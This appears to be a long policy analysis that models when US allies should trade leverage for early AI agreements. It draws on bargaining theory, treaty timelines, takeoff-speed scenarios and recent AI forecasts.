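| d | Durability: the share of the promised protection that survives the shift | 0.5 |
| k | Price of an agreement now | 10 |
| k′ | Price of the same agreement after a warning | 20 |
| r | Chance that a warning comes in time to sign | 0.9 or 0.5 |

The price is whatever the ally gives up, measured in the same units as the loss. If the ally settles now, it pays k for certain. If the lead then arrives, it still suffers the part of the loss that the agreement fails to prevent. Its expected cost is

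k + P(1 − d)L

If it waits and no lead arrives, it pays nothing. If a lead does arrive, a warning in time lets it choose between buying the agreement late and going without. With no warning, it suffers the full loss. The expected cost of waiting is

P[r × min(k′ + (1 − d)L, L) + (1 − r)L]

Taking P(1 − d)L from both costs leaves the rule. The ally should settle now when

k < P[r × min(k′, dL) + (1 − r)dL]

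The right-hand side is the most the ally should pay today. If there is a 90% chance of a warning in time, this limit is 0.3 × (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 50) = 6.9. The agreement costs 10, so the ally should wait. If the chance of a warning is only 50%, the limit rises to 10.5 and the ally should settle. Settling is the better choice whenever the chance of a warning is below about 56%.

| Expected cost to the ally | Warning 90% likely | Warning 50% likely |
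| --- | --- | --- |
| Settle now | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Wait, and sign if warned | 21.9 | 25.5 |
| Never sign | 30.0 | 30.0 |

In both columns, settling now is better than never signing. A minister who asks only whether the agreement is better than nothing would therefore sign in both cases, which would be a mistake in the first.

Bernanke's rule leads to the same answer and makes the reason easier to see. If the ally settles early, there is a 70% chance that no lead arrives and it has wasted 10, so its expected loss is 7. Waiting hurts the ally only if the lead does arrive. If it was warned in time, it then gives up 10 more for the agreement. If it was not, it misses protection worth 50 that it could have had for 10, a net loss of 40. With a 90% chance of a warning, the expected loss from waiting is 3.9, so waiting is better. With a 50% chance, it is 7.5, so settling early is better.

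If the ally is sure to be warned in time, the right-hand side of the rule is 6 whether the loss is 100 or 100,000. The ally should then wait however terrible a decisive lead would be, because it will sign before the lead arrives. The size of the loss matters only when the warning might fail. With a 90% chance of a warning, a loss of a little over 300 instead of 100 would justify settling now. People who argue for early settlement because the stakes are enormous are therefore assuming that the warning might fail, and they should say how likely they think that is.

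Better contract terms do not always make an early agreement worthwhile either. When a warning is 90% likely, even an agreement that keeps all of its promised protection is worth at most 8.4 today, so the ally should still refuse to give up 10 for it. When a warning is 50% likely, the same agreement is worth up to 18, but one that keeps less than about 47% of its promised protection is not worth 10.

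The later price is probably the hardest of the six quantities to guess. I have doubled it, but the increase could be much larger. The leader will usually see the same warning signs as the ally, and a leader that expects to manage without foreign chips in two years will pay less for them now. Other allies may also be asking for terms at the same time. With a 90% chance of a warning, settling now is better if the later price exceeds about 31. If the later price reaches 50, it equals the value that a late agreement protects, so a warning is useless. The ally should then pay up to 15 today, just as it would if it expected no warning.

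Making the concession easier to take back can also change the answer. Pindyck considers policies that let a government recover part of its costs if it later reverses them. If the ally in the first column could recover about 45% of the price whenever no lead arrived, it should settle now instead of waiting. Concessions are easier to take back if the ally leases land for a data centre instead of selling it, or pays in yearly instalments instead of in advance.

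A faster shift would probably make a warning less likely, which makes settling more attractive, but it would probably also make an agreement less durable, which reduces the appeal of settling.

### What quiet years teach

An ally that waits learns something even if the shift doesn't arrive. Suppose a government thinks the chance of the shift arriving each year is either 30% or 2%, and considers the two equally likely. Its overall estimate for the coming year is then 16%.

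A year without a shift is more likely in the slow world, so each one raises the odds that the government is in that world. The chance of two years in a row without a shift is 0.7² = 0.49 in the fast world and 0.98² = 0.96 in the slow one. After two such years, the chance that the government is in the fast world is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.96), or 34%.

| Quiet years so far | Chance of being in the fast world | Chance of a shift in the next year | Chance of a shift within five years |
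| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 16% | 46% |
| 1 | 42% | 14% | 40% |
| 2 | 34% | 11% | 34% |
| 5 | 16% | 6% | 21% |
| 10 | 3% | 3% | 12% |

A government that plans five years ahead can use the last column as P in the rule. With the other values unchanged, an ally with a 90% chance of a warning should settle when P is above about 43%, and one with a 50% chance should settle when P is above about 29%. The ally with a 90% chance should therefore settle at the start, but wait if it has not signed by the end of the first quiet year. The ally with a 50% chance should be willing to settle until it has seen four quiet years.

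If the price stays at 10 and the ally learns only that no shift has happened yet, the case for signing will never be stronger than it is today. It therefore makes little sense here to plan on waiting a few years without a shift and then signing. The ally should either sign now or wait for a warning.

How much a government learns from waiting depends on what it believed at the start. Bernanke represents an investor's opinion as an urn of black and white marbles, with the share of white marbles equal to the estimated chance of some event. Each observation adds one marble, so a year without a shift adds a black one. A ministry that starts with 4 white marbles in 25 puts the yearly chance of a shift at 16%, and two quiet years lower that only to about 15%. If it starts with 16 white marbles in 100, the estimate hardly moves. A government undecided between two very different views of AI learns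 much faster than one with a single, settled estimate.

Quiet years can also raise the estimated chance that the shift will come in the next year. Suppose a government is certain that the shift will come within ten years and thinks each year equally likely. The chance for the first year is 10%. After two quiet years, the chance for the next year is 12.5%, and after five it is 20%, because fewer years remain. Someone who believes that AI is steadily approaching a known threshold should reason more like this, and should become more anxious to settle as quiet years pass.

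A year without a decisive lead can still bring evidence that a shift is more likely. Suppose that, in the two-world example, AI begins to speed up the leader's own AI research during the first year, and that this is three times as likely in the fast world as in the slow one. The chance of being in the fast world then rises from 50% to 68%, even though no shift has arrived, and the chance of a shift in the next year rises from 16% to 21%. Governments that wait should decide in advance which developments would change their estimates. Otherwise they may treat years of rapid progress as reassuring simply because their chips still sell.

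### Hidden progress and false alarms

Arrow and Fisher's result depends on what Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) calls "independent learning", meaning that information arrives with time whatever the decision-maker does. This assumption is reasonable for a forest, whose value nobody is trying to conceal, but less reasonable for another country's AI programme, because an American laboratory could train a much stronger model and tell nobody outside Washington.

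Suppose the ally in the example above notices only half of all shifts in the year they happen. After one year without seeing a shift, there is a 9% chance that one has already arrived. Seeing nothing is also weaker evidence against the fast world, lowering its probability to 46% rather than 42%. Secrecy also lowers r, which is a larger problem, because an ally that cannot see a shift when it happens is unlikely to have seen it coming.

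Doubt about hidden programmes can lead states to act by mistake as well as too late. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, described earlier, only hidden arms programmes lead to preventive war, because a state that can arm unseen may hope to present its rivals with a *fait accompli*, a change already complete when they discover it. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) concludes that rivals who know this may attack without conclusive evidence. Its example is the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, where the invaders found no active programme to build weapons of mass destruction.

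Debs and Monteiro add that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that isn't arming. One reason may be that the fear of attack deters states from arming, so a larger share of those that look suspicious are not arming. Suppose that 80% of states that are arming look suspicious, and 20% of those that are not. If half of all states are arming, 80% of the suspicious ones are arming. If the fear of attack has deterred all but a tenth of states, only 31% of the suspicious ones are arming.

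An ally's false alarm is much less destructive, because it leads to an unnecessary agreement rather than a war. But false alarms still make waiting less attractive. In the earlier example, the ally with a 90% chance of a warning might also see a false warning when no lead is coming, and give up 20 in a later settlement. If the chance of a false warning in that case is above about 22%, the ally does better to settle now and give up 10.

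An ally can act on weaker evidence than an attacker should, because its mistakes do less harm. In the example, an ally that signs a late agreement gives up 20 but avoids a loss of 50 if the lead arrives, so signing is worthwhile once the chance of a lead is above 40%. A government that insists on 90% confidence will rarely sign an agreement it doesn't need, but it will probably lose its leverage before it has enough evidence to act.

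### A leader that plays for time

An ally that receives a warning in time still needs the leader to negotiate with it. By then, the leader has a good reason to delay, because once it has its lead it may not have to offer anything in return for the ally's cooperation.

*The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiation* (Dong 2023) studies this problem between adversaries. When Japan and Russia began talks over Manchuria in August 1903, Russian diplomats blamed their slow replies on bureaucratic procedure, illness in the royal family and the emperor's holidays. Japan was patient at first, but as the months passed it concluded that Russia was using the time to strengthen its forces in the region, and in 1904 Japan went to war.

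In January 1915, Japan presented China with the Twenty-One Demands, which would have given Japan control over important parts of the Chinese government. The Chinese foreign minister, Lu Tseng-Tsiang, stalled by pleading poor health and the need to consult his president, and by having tea and cigarettes served at meetings that lasted three hours. Meanwhile, China leaked the demands to Britain and the United States. Japan was trusting and did not expect China's position to improve, so it kept talking. By May, foreign opposition was so strong that Japan dropped the most objectionable demands.

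In Dong's model, a state that drags out negotiations may be *rising*, and gain power from the delay, or *static*, and have delayed by accident. The other side does not know which kind of state it faces, and can attack or keep waiting. Under the model's formulas, it attacks after any delay if it thinks the chance that the state is rising is above a cutoff. With the values Dong uses for the charts, and a rise from 0.35 to 0.8 in what the rising state could get by fighting, the cutoff is 44% if the other side can tell deliberate delays from accidental ones, and only 26% if it cannot.

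The other side's ignorance can therefore preserve peace or lead to an attack, depending on how suspicious that side is to begin with. If its initial suspicion is below 26%, a rising state can stall, blame circumstances and complete its rise in peace. Between 26% and 44%, the other side knows that a rising state would exploit its ignorance, so it attacks in cases where it would have tolerated a plainly accidental delay.

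Each delay also raises the suspicion that the other state is rising, provided that accidental delays are rare enough. Suppose that talks with a static state stall by accident 45% of the time, and that a rising state always stalls and has a 30% chance of completing its rise in each period. Each time talks stall and no shift appears, the odds of facing a rising state are multiplied by 0.7/0.45, or about 1.6. Someone who initially puts the chance of facing a rising state at 20% will put it at 28% after one delay, 38% after two and 48% after three.

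An ally negotiating with Washington has the same difficulty interpreting delays, and many American delays have genuine causes. Dong mentions that opposition from labour and environmental groups and from industries competing with imports held up trade agreements with South Korea, Colombia and Panama in Congress. A delayed AI agreement could have a similarly innocent cause, or the administration could be blaming Congress while it waits for a stronger position. In the second case, South Korea could respond only by withholding chips or other cooperation until the talks resumed, which would help only while the United States still needed them.

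The r in the settle-or-wait rule therefore has to cover both seeing the evidence in time and getting a deal signed. An ally might have an 80% chance of seeing the evidence in time and a 70% chance of then getting the leader to sign before the shift. The combined chance is 56%, which in the example is very close to the point where settling and waiting are equally good. A government that considered only its intelligence services would use 80% and wait with more confidence than it should.

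An ally becomes suspicious only after several rounds of delay, and if it opens talks only after a warning, it may not have that many rounds left. It would be better placed if it had already negotiated smaller AI agreements with Washington in quiet years, because it would know how long an ordinary American delay lasts.

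## How a forecast of fast takeoff changes the calculation

A *fast takeoff* is a jump from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI within months or a few years. Forecasters disagree about how likely that is. If one allied government expects the change to take ten years and another expects it to take one, they could disagree about whether to sign an agreement now, even if they agree on how much power such AI would give the United States and how likely the United States is to get it first.

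### The same shift in many steps

In Slantchev's model, peace becomes impossible when the declining side's chance of winning suddenly falls from 0.7 to 0.1. Slantchev also divides a single shift into smaller steps and lets the two sides bargain again after each one. Adding steps reduces what the declining side loses between negotiations. With enough steps, the rising side can make up for each loss with a concession, so rivals can adjust to slow change that would have led to war if it had happened at once.

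Powell's condition shows this. Suppose that everything the two sides will ever divide is worth 1 and that war would destroy a fifth of it, so peace saves them 0.20. Suppose also that both sides value next year 5% less than this year, and that the rising side's chance of winning goes from 0.3 to 0.9. If the shift takes one year, it improves the rising side's position by 0.44, which is more than peace saves, so bargaining breaks down. If the same shift takes six years, the largest improvement in any one year is 0.06, which is less than peace saves.

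Passing this test every year is not enough, however. Krainin (2015) shows that relatively slow but persistent shifts can also cause preventive war, and that the war may come only after some delay. The reason is that the rising side can concede at most what there is to divide in the years before the shift is complete. It cannot give away the strength it will have at the end. Bargaining therefore also breaks down if, for any number of years n,

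δⁿM₁(t+n) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

This is Powell's condition stretched over n years instead of one.

| Length of the shift | Largest change in one year | Change over the whole shift | Saved by peace | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.20 | Breakdown |
| 6 years | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.20 | Breakdown |
| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.20 | A bargain exists |

A bargain is possible under the ten-year shift because both sides care less about more distant outcomes. But the rising side still has to concede almost everything in the meantime.

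An ally will not fight, but a slow shift still helps it by giving it time to renegotiate. In the earlier example, the leader would lose 0.25 by breaking its word, so it keeps any promise that exceeds the ally's leverage by no more than 0.25. If the ally's leverage drops from 0.50 to 0.05 all at once, the leader breaks a promise of 0.40 immediately. If the leverage drops by 0.15 a year, the leader keeps that promise for the first two years and breaks it in the third. The ally can use those two years to negotiate a smaller promise that the leader would keep.

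Krainin's warning applies here too. An ally that accepts a tolerable loss every year may still end up with 0.05.

### How long an agreement takes

Trade deals provide some of the best evidence on how much warning an ally would need. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. On average, governments took 28 months from announcing talks to reaching a deal. This average excludes talks that failed.

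Negotiations took longer when more countries took part and when the countries came from different regions. Richer countries and those more open to trade finished sooner. The effect of group size is clearest in global trade talks. In 1947, 23 countries completed the first round in six months, while the round that ended in 1994 took 123 countries more than seven years. Allies that bargain with Washington as a group may have more leverage, but they will probably need more warning of a power shift to reach a deal in time.

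The United States has been somewhat quicker in its bilateral trade deals. The World Economic Forum's *Just how long do trade deals take to agree?* (2016) reports research by the Peterson Institute for International Economics on 20 of them. On average, they took a year and a half to agree and more than three and a half years to reach implementation. The deal with Jordan was agreed in four months, while the deal with Panama took over three years to agree and came into effect eight and a half years after talks began.

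A formal treaty also needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Kelley and Pevehouse report in *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* that multilateral treaties take about two years to reach the Senate and another two to be ratified. A quarter of those the United States signs are never ratified.

Opposition is only part of the explanation. Kelley and Pevehouse argue that a treaty competes with domestic legislation for the Senate's time and the president's political capital, and may lose out even when enough senators support it. They find that presidents with more support in Congress are less likely to send it treaties, which makes sense if those presidents have better uses for the time. The Senate can move quickly when it wants to, as it did in 2003, when it approved NATO's new members within about two months of the American signature. An ally that needs a treaty during a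 fast takeoff would have to hope for similar speed from a Congress with many other urgent decisions to make about AI.

AI might shorten the talks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI negotiators could exchange secrets, output only the agreed deal and forget the rest. But it also warns that some problems will arise before AI is good enough to help with them. An ally's loss of leverage could easily be one of these. The paper describes a scenario in which AI compresses a century of progress into a decade. At that pace, 28 months of talks would span about 23 years of ordinary progress, and the terms might cover technology that was obsolete by the time they were signed.

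Governments can sign an agreement much faster if it isn't binding. Britain and the United States signed a Technology Prosperity Deal in September 2025, covering AI, quantum computing and civil nuclear energy. The Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025) reported in December that Washington had suspended it. British officials said the suspension followed American demands for concessions in other areas of trade. In Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said Britain must make "substantial progress" in trade talks before the deal could resume.

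The deal's terms allowed for the suspension. TechInformed notes that the deal created no legally binding obligations, depended on progress in the wider trade agreement, and let either side leave by written notice. The suspension came after three months, with no sudden change in the balance of power to explain it. A quick memorandum therefore makes an ally more likely to have a signed document in time, but the document may offer little protection.

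### Three speeds compared

The settle-or-wait rule from the previous section includes r, the chance that a warning comes in time to sign. We can now connect r to the speed of takeoff. Let m be the average warning time in months, and suppose that an agreement takes 12 months to negotiate. That is faster than the average American trade deal but much slower than Jordan's. If the ally's leverage is equally likely to disappear in each month after the warning, as long as it has lasted until then, warning time follows an exponential distribution and

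r = exp(−12/m)

The average can be misleading because many warnings will be much shorter. Even if the average is ten years, the ally has about a 10% chance of getting less than a year of warning.

The table shows the rule's results at three speeds. The other numbers are unchanged: a 30% chance of a decisive lead, a loss of 100 without an agreement, and an agreement that requires giving up 10 today or 20 after a warning. I rounded r to two decimal places.

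| | Slow | Fast | Very fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average warning time (m) | 120 months | 7.5 months | 4 months |
| Chance of signing in time (r) | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Durability (d) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Most the ally should pay today | 7.8 | 13.2 | 4.5 |
| Price today | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Better choice | Wait | Settle | Do not buy the promise |

In the slow case, the ally should wait, because it can nearly always sign after a warning and gives up nothing if no lead arrives. In the fast case, it should settle now, because it would usually run out of time after a warning and half of the promised protection would survive. In the very fast case, it has even less time, but an agreement would prevent only 15 of the 100 it stands to lose. With a 30% chance of a decisive lead, that protection is worth 4.5 today, which is too little to justify signing now. The ally should not sign after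 a warning either, since it would then have to give up 20 to save 15.

All these numbers are assumptions, and the durability figures are the weakest. If durability in the very fast case were 0.35 instead of 0.15, the ally could concede up to 10.3 and should settle. The next table separates the two effects of speed by showing the most the ally should concede at each combination of warning time and durability.

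| Average warning time | Durability 0.80 | Durability 0.50 | Durability 0.15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 months | 7.8 | 6.9 | 4.5 |
| 24 months | 13.0 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 7.5 months | 20.4 | 13.2 | 4.5 |
| 4 months | 23.1 | 14.6 | 4.5 |

Less warning makes an early agreement more valuable in the first two columns. It makes no difference in the last column, where protection is so weak that the ally would not use the warning to acquire it. A faster takeoff moves the ally down the table, toward less warning, and probably to the right, toward weaker protection. Whether the ally should offer more or less for an early agreement depends on how far it moves in each direction.

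The length of the negotiations matters almost as much as the speed of takeoff. If the agreement in the slow case takes three and a half years to implement, the chance of finishing in time falls to 70% and the ally should concede up to about 11, so it should start now. If the talks in the fast case take only four months, like Jordan's, the chance rises to 59% and the limit falls to 9.7, so the ally should wait. Officials may therefore do more to let their government wait by preparing a binding text in advance than by improving the forecast.

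The rule also assumes that the two sides could sign an early settlement today. If negotiating one takes a year too, an ally that wants protection by next December needs to open talks this December, before it has any clear evidence that a lead is coming.

### Does a faster takeoff always favour an early agreement?

The usual argument for signing early, which Forethought makes, is that the ally's leverage is shrinking. This is a good reason to expect that the ally will have to concede more later, but it also matters whether the promise it gets in return would survive the shift. If the promise would not survive, signing now is a bad deal even if the ally would have to concede twice as much for the same promise next year.

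*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives a different reason for haste. It argues that some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out, so the chance to make them is lost once they find out. Forethought's summary of the paper, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, calls the case for at least some early deals "fairly compelling". It also proposes capping the share of future resources that anyone could stake and letting the parties void deals that were clearly misconceived when they were made.

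If this argument is right, an ally cannot rely on being able to buy the agreement after a warning, whatever it offers. The most it should pay today is then PdL, which is 24 in the slow case, 15 in the fast case and 4.5 in the very fast case. This gives the ally a strong reason to settle early even if takeoff is slow, but a promise with a durability of 0.15 is still worth little.

For a fast takeoff to favour early agreement, enough of the agreement has to survive. With the numbers used here, durability must be at least 54% when the average warning time is 24 months, 37% when it is 7.5 months and 34% when it is 4 months. An ally with less warning can accept a less durable agreement, but the requirement never falls below 33%. In general, it cannot fall below

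k / (P × L)

which is the price divided by the expected loss. The claim that fast takeoff *always* favours early agreement is true only if durability stays above the required level however fast AI develops.

The claim would be stronger if a fast takeoff also made a decisive lead more likely, but in the very fast case the chance of a lead would have to rise from 30% to more than 67% before the agreement was worth 10. A fast takeoff could also raise the stakes. If the loss were 230 instead of 100, and the agreement still prevented 15% of it, the ally should sign. But the amount prevented may not grow with the loss, because a fixed penalty for breaking the promise, like the 0.25 in the earlier example, can prevent only a limited amount of loss.

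Durability might fall less than expected, because a takeoff that lasts a few months could begin and end under the same American president. The ally would then have less reason to worry about a hostile successor than in a ten-year takeoff, which would include at least two presidential elections. This is only partly reassuring, since the administration that suspended Britain's technology deal in 2025 was the same one that had signed it.

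Forethought's more ambitious answer is to build the promise into the AI. The United States would design its superintelligence to refuse to attack or otherwise overpower middle powers. The promise could then hold even after the ally had lost its leverage, as it would need to in a very fast takeoff.

However, as Forethought acknowledges, the restriction would be binding only if the United States could not get around it by retraining the system, switching it off, building a stronger one or changing the law. That would mean permanently handing military and political power to AI, which Americans might reasonably regard as insane. Britain or Japan would also find it very hard to verify the restriction. If it can't be made binding, a faster takeoff would leave the ally relying on American goodwill.

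In a LessWrong post, eva b calls this strategy the "Vassal's Wager", in which an ally sides with a superpower and hopes that the superpower will respect the ally's sovereignty after gaining a decisive lead. The post instead recommends that middle powers make a binding agreement among themselves to prevent the development of superintelligence. An ally might still take the wager if it has to give up very little, but it should not give up valuable leverage.

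An ally also has to decide without knowing how fast takeoff will be. Suppose it assigns a 20% probability to the slow case, 60% to the fast case and 20% to the very fast case. The weighted average of the three limits is 10.4, which is more than the 10 it would give up under the agreement, so it should settle. If new evidence of a faster takeoff changes those probabilities to 10%, 40% and 50%, the average falls to 8.3, and the ally should no longer accept the same agreement.

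A fast takeoff would also leave allies less chance to learn from each other. According to WITA's *How to Strike Trade Deals in Record Time*, countries that negotiate early in trade talks with the Trump administration may get softer terms, while those that wait can see what Washington cares about and avoid other countries' mistakes. South Korea could learn a lot by watching Japan negotiate for a year, but it could not safely wait that long if its own leverage was likely to disappear within eight months.

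An ally that expects a very fast takeoff can still bargain while it has leverage. It should ask for things it will receive before the shift and can keep using without American help, such as money, equipment or training for its own engineers. A data centre on its territory is less useful for this purpose if the American company that supplies the models can switch them off from abroad.

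## What is known about a decisive lead, its date and its speed

The examples so far have used invented numbers for the chance of a decisive lead (30%) and the average warning time (4 to 120 months). Evidence on the real values comes from growth models, surveys of forecasters and, since the autumn of 2026, measurements inside the companies that build AI. Most of this evidence is about milestones such as AI that can replace programmers, and very little is directly about a decisive lead. These milestones might come years before an ally loses its leverage, or shortly after.

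### Could one country outgrow the others?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that an intelligence explosion, in which AI makes technology advance far faster than before, is more likely than not this century and may well begin within a decade. This is a forecast of rapid change, which need not leave one country dominant. If Japan and the United States went through it together, Japan might keep most of its leverage.

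Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how the gains could end up in one place without any fighting. At present, two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Once AI and robots can do nearly all work, a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output, so a bigger economy grows faster than a smaller one. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

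Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k sets the overall pace. Suppose that a leader starts with 60% of world output, everyone else has 40%, and the two don't trade. By the time the leader's economy is ten times its original size, its share is 86%. When it is a hundred times its original size, its share is 98%.

The leader has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world trading as one bloc. The United States produces about a quarter. If it started from that share, the bloc would outgrow it, and under the same equation the American share would be below 5% once the bloc had grown tenfold. But Forethought thinks a lead in AI could plausibly take the United States past half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would put the American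 share at about 70%. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect human-level AI to speed up growth much.

The United States also can't make everything it needs. Without the Dutch company ASML, for instance, it would have to rediscover ASML's methods before it could produce more advanced chips. Forethought imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third. If the US economy were doubling every year or faster, it could make up that loss quickly, so the United States could threaten to stop trading unless it got better terms. It could also reduce its dependence gradually. Dutch leverage could therefore shrink well before anyone in America built a working substitute for ASML's machines.

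Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection. OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, was enough to make similar systems easier to build. Foreign companies can train models on the answers of American ones, and hackers can steal technology that is not for sale. To prevent copying, Washington would have to stop American companies from making profitable sales abroad.

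Those sales could spread a great deal of technology. In Forethought's example, American AI teaches German workers to build better robots in German factories, and Germany then has the robots. A single American supplier could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains, but if several suppliers competed, the German companies might keep most of them. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying, and is unsure whether any country would make that effort.

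A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that leaks would become rare once AI did the research, because no human would know the important secrets. The commenter thinks even a small country could outgrow the rest with a head start of years, or perhaps months, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. The point about leaks answers the worry about spies better than the one about sales. It also describes companies with much better security than today's. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says Anthropic and OpenAI are not yet secure against current AI agents.

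Forethought thinks the most likely version is a joint effort in which the United States and its allies, which already produce more than half of world output, extend their controls on chip exports and together outgrow authoritarian countries. Allies such as Britain and Japan would be part of this group, but the exclusion would set a precedent that could be used against them. If 51 equal members of a group of 100 can exclude the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later exclude the remaining 25. Forethought suggests that a shared ideology or a credible commitment might prevent the second exclusion, but an ally would then be relying on a promise that might not last.

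The argument for permanent economic dominance has several steps, and nobody has observed any of them. That supports Patell and Guest's scepticism about a decisive strategic advantage. Even without one, an ally could lose most of its leverage if the United States had 40% of world output and could produce at home whatever the ally now sells.

### The gap between the United States and China

The gap between American and Chinese AI affects what an ally can ask for. If China is close behind, the United States needs allied chips and data centre sites to stay ahead. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek also publish models that anyone can download, so an ally that lost access to American models could use those instead.

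The AI Futures Project's update reports that China is about four months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best score on that index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a four-month gap is about 5 points. According to the update, the index arguably understates the gap. If China were only four months behind, it should already have had a model about as good as an early version of Claude Mythos, and the group believes it did not. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in 2025, China was about six months behind at this stage, which the group still considers basically right.

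Limits on computing power could widen the gap. The update calls 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing power, but acknowledges little confidence in the figure. If a chip shortage slowed Chinese progress from 15 points a year to 12 while American progress stayed at 15, a 5-point gap would grow to 11 points in two years, or about nine months of American progress. Copying helps narrow the gap, because a follower can save computing power by using methods that others have already tested.

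A gap of a few months also represents a larger difference in capability when progress is faster. At ten times today's pace, a country four months behind would be missing more than three years of progress at the current rate. A small, stable gap is therefore weak evidence against a later decisive lead if takeoff is fast, but fairly good evidence if takeoff is slow.

### What the forecasts of dates measure

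The current forecasts seem to contradict each other by decades, partly because they are about different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AI on sale that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters | The same | Median 2047 |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
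| AI Futures Project's model, with one author's inputs | AI worth more to a leading company than all its human programmers | 70% by January 2030 |

The first two rows come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed a standing panel in April and May. The panel's superforecasters are people with strong records of prediction. Under the panel's demanding definition, artificial general intelligence (AGI) must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every profession, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

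The median dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' answers imply a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The answers are also very spread out, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065 if AGI arrives before 2100.

The panel's milestone also requires the AI to be commercially available. If an American company built such a system and used it only in-house, the milestone would not be met, even though an ally's leverage might already be collapsing. The panel's dates are therefore a poor guide to this case, which allies should fear most.

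The panel has also underestimated the pace of progress on at least one near-term question. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the longest software tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with 80% reliability. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for the early version of Mythos. One miss on a software benchmark is fairly weak evidence about law or medicine in 2050, but a government shouldn't treat the panel's dates as the earliest plausible ones.

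Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave the 65% estimate in November 2026 and called it provisional. Minimal AGI is roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can. That is a much lower standard than beating nine out of ten professionals in every field. The different definitions explain part of the gap between 2027 and 2050, but Legg probably also expects faster progress than the panel.

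The event in the last row is what the AI Futures Project calls an Automated Coder. The leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The update's simplest way of dating this starts from *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers today. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the authors assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If U is today's uplift, D is the number of months in which uplift minus 1 doubles, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, the wait in months is

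D × log₂[19 / (U − 1)]

One author's median estimates are an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of 5 months, which give a wait of 21 months and a date in 2028. The inputs are very uncertain. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated their own average uplift at 4. The authors think such surveys probably exaggerate, but they use the surveys to calculate a doubling time of about 3.5 months.

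| Uplift today | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 23 months | 33 months |
| 2 | 15 months | 21 months |
| 4 | 9 months | 13 months |

Serious disagreement about how much AI helps today therefore moves the date by less than two years. The larger doubt is whether the exponential trend will last. Another author thinks unreliable AI judgement could slow the trend, and puts the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at 60%, not the model's 70%.

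The group also compares its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, with events so far and finds that reality has moved at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. One author is reassured that the different methods agree closely, but the same few people chose the inputs for all of them, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

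All of the group's forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it. An ally that thinks Washington might restrict training should expect somewhat later dates.

Automated coding would also speed up research much less than it speeds up coding. Suppose that coding takes up half of a research team's time and AI makes it 20 times faster. The team's work then goes only 1.9 times faster, because the other half takes as long as before. To gain a decisive lead, the leader would still have to automate the rest of the research, turn the results into economic or military power, and stay ahead of imitators.

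### How fast is AI speeding up its own development?

A fast takeoff requires AI to do much of the work of improving AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures on how much of this work AI already does at OpenAI. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

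The mix of tasks also changed over those months, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Success depends heavily on the type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

These rates are still too low for agents to run long projects alone. If a project had ten steps, each with a 79% chance of success, and nobody corrected mistakes, it would succeed about 9% of the time. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgement and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights about training.

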